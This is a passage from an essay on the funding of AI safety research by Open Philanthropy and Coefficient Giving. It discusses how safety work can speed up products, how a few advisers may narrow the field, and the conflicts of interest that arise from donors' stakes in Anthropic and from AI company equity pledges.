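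The same problem arises with training programmes and with safety research that makes products more useful, as learning from human feedback did. MATS alumni are a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies, where they may prevent accidents but may also help the companies release products sooner. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought safety research worked best close to the most advanced systems. If they were right, a funder can't get the benefits of that research without accepting some of this risk.

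Another worry is that one large funder with a small circle of advisers might narrow the field. The MIRI review is the best early example. All four advisers worked mainly on machine learning, and they judged MIRI's mathematical approach unfavourably. Researchers who wanted funding could reasonably conclude that they should work on something closer to the advisers' own research.

The grants are evidence against a simple version of this charge. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly because it was so different, and later agreed to cover about half its budget. Staff were often reluctant to supply too much of a grantee's income, although they admitted in 2017 that they had been less able to avoid this with AI safety groups than with OpenAI. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical safety grants, many through an open call for proposals, though it had chosen the call's research topics.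 Berger warned against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who carry out the funder's plan.

Some of the funder's money now also depends on the companies whose risks it wants to reduce. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have no stake in OpenAI, but Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the stake was worth an estimated $500 million by November 2025. The couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year to direct any large return to philanthropy and avoid suspicion of a conflict of interest.

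Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, estimated that these pledges would be worth about $38 billion if Anthropic went public at its February 2026 valuation. Berger expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

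Giving the profits away removes the most obvious conflict of interest, because the donors do not become richer, but the money available for charity still depends on how the companies perform. The Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it would benefit from such investments. If an AI company's shares rise, there will be more money for bednets, so even a funder with no interest in personal profit has a reason to want the company to do well.
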